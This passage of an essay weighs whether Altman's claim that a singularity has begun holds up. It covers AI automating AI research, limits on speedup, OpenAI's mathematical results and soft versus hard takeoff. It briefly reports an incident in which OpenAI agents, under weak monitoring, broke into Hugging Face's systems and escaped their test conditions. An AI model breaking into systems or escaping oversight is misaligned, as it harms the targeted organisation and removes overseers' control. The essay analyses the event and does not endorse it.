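In The Atlantic's *The Singularity Is Not What It Seems* (2026), Matteo Wong and Charlie Warzel saw signs that a singularity of human making may already be here, driven by competition between companies, the money behind them and their inadequate safeguards. "It's not God in the machine; it's us," they wrote. The incident fits this description well, because people at OpenAI chose the test conditions and let the tests continue after warnings. But the description leaves out superhuman machines, which Vinge considered essential, so someone could accept it and still think Altman was wrong about a singularity in the classical sense.

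### Evidence that AI is improving AI

A break-in is at best indirect evidence about self-improvement. How much AI research AI can already do is more useful evidence. In early August, Axios reported that the industry had not achieved full recursive self-improvement. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the huge computer systems that training requires. But parts of the process were starting to work, and companies were organising around it. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, had left to lead work on recursive self-improvement at OpenAI. Discovery Loop, the company that Jeff Dean left Google to start, planned to use its automated research system first on its own AI designs.

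Axios also relayed a bolder claim from Anthropic, that Claude already helped to build more powerful AI and might soon do almost all of the research and engineering itself. The claim about Claude's current role bears directly on the self-improvement test, but the rest is Anthropic's forecast about its own product.

Automating even a large share of the work would not necessarily make research much faster. If AI instantly did the work that now takes people a quarter of their time, the other three quarters would still take as long as before, so research would go only about a third faster. If AI instantly did 90% of the work, research would go ten times as fast. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from automating the last and perhaps hardest part.

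80,000 Hours estimates that if models could match a mid-level engineer, existing data centres could supply the equivalent of millions of engineers for AI research. It compares the effect to giving about 100 assistants to each person working on the most advanced AI, a group that probably numbers fewer than 10,000. But someone would still have to decide which experiments the assistants should run and interpret the results. The change would be bigger if models could do the work of top researchers with little human direction.

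Nothing in the attack on Hugging Face shows that OpenAI's agents could invent a better way to train models. That takes different skills from breaking into a company's systems, so hacking ability is a poor measure of progress towards the singularity.

The mathematical results of 2026 offer more support for Altman's remark. Axios reported that by August, OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

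These results are mainly relevant to the test of exceeding human intelligence. By OpenAI's account, its model made progress on problems that specialists had long left unsolved, which goes well beyond anything the agents did in July. The results still fall short of Good's definition, which covers every intellectual activity. A machine can be brilliant at mathematics without being better than people at running an experiment or a company.

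Ideas can also be harder to test in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can often check a proof with little computation, so a model can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. Testing a new way to train AI can require a large and expensive experiment, and small experiments may give the wrong result. These delays could act as the floor in the example above, keeping growth fast but steady even if AI became very good at having ideas.

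People who follow this evidence closely still disagree about where it leads. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, gave a sceptic's case against expecting one soon. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, doubted that AI safety discussions should centre on the question at all. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separated three claims that people often run together:

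- AI will soon automate most AI research and greatly speed it up.
- This will quickly produce systems far better than people at almost every mental task.
- Those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards.

Anthropic's account of Claude's work gives some support to the direction of the first claim, but much less to the other two. Someone can accept that AI increasingly helps to build AI without accepting that the rest will follow quickly.

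### Could Altman's claim turn out to be false?

Altman's gradual sense of "singularity" is harder to test than Good's or Vinge's, but the idea of a slow transition predates him. Vinge's lecture notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), distinguish a "hard takeoff", which takes very little time, from a "soft takeoff", which takes years and may have no agreed beginning or end. They list Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts Altman's gradual change with an "unmistakable break" in Kurzweil's version, but by Vinge's classification the two versions are closer than that contrast suggests. When Altman published "The Gentle Singularity" in 2025, Fortune (2025) also put him in the slow or "slowish" takeoff camp.

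Even a soft takeoff has to lead to superhuman intelligence, which Vinge treated as the essential feature of the singularity. Saying "we are in it" therefore includes a forecast that the transition will continue. If AI progress levelled off for many years before machines surpassed people, Altman would have been wrong in July 2026, although no one could have proved it that month. Vinge described how the transition might fail: people would be unable to automate the design of computer hardware, so it would stop improving, leaving them with very powerful machines but no runaway growth in intelligence.

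Almost any advance in AI fits the claim that the singularity has begun. As Quiroz-Gutierrez observed, each new thing AI can do could count as another sign that the transformation has arrived. The escape is almost no evidence either way, because it was about equally likely whether AI was about to improve itself rapidly or about to hit a plateau. In either case, capable agents with weak monitoring and an open connection could have broken into Hugging Face.

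Altman's dated predictions are easier to check than whether a "singularity" has begun. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that can work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world. The mathematical results bear out the first prediction, which some people doubted when he made it. It is too early to judge the second. Al Jazeera reports that he has also predicted that AI will surpass human intelligence in every area by 2030. That prediction is close to Good's test, and 2030 is the last year of Vinge's forecast.

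Evidence of runaway progress would have to come from AI development itself. Companies could report how long each generation of models takes to build, how much human research went into it, and how much better it is than the last. If development times kept shrinking while people did less of the work, that would be a much stronger sign of runaway progress than another escape. One year's figures would not be enough, since steady and runaway growth look alike at first.
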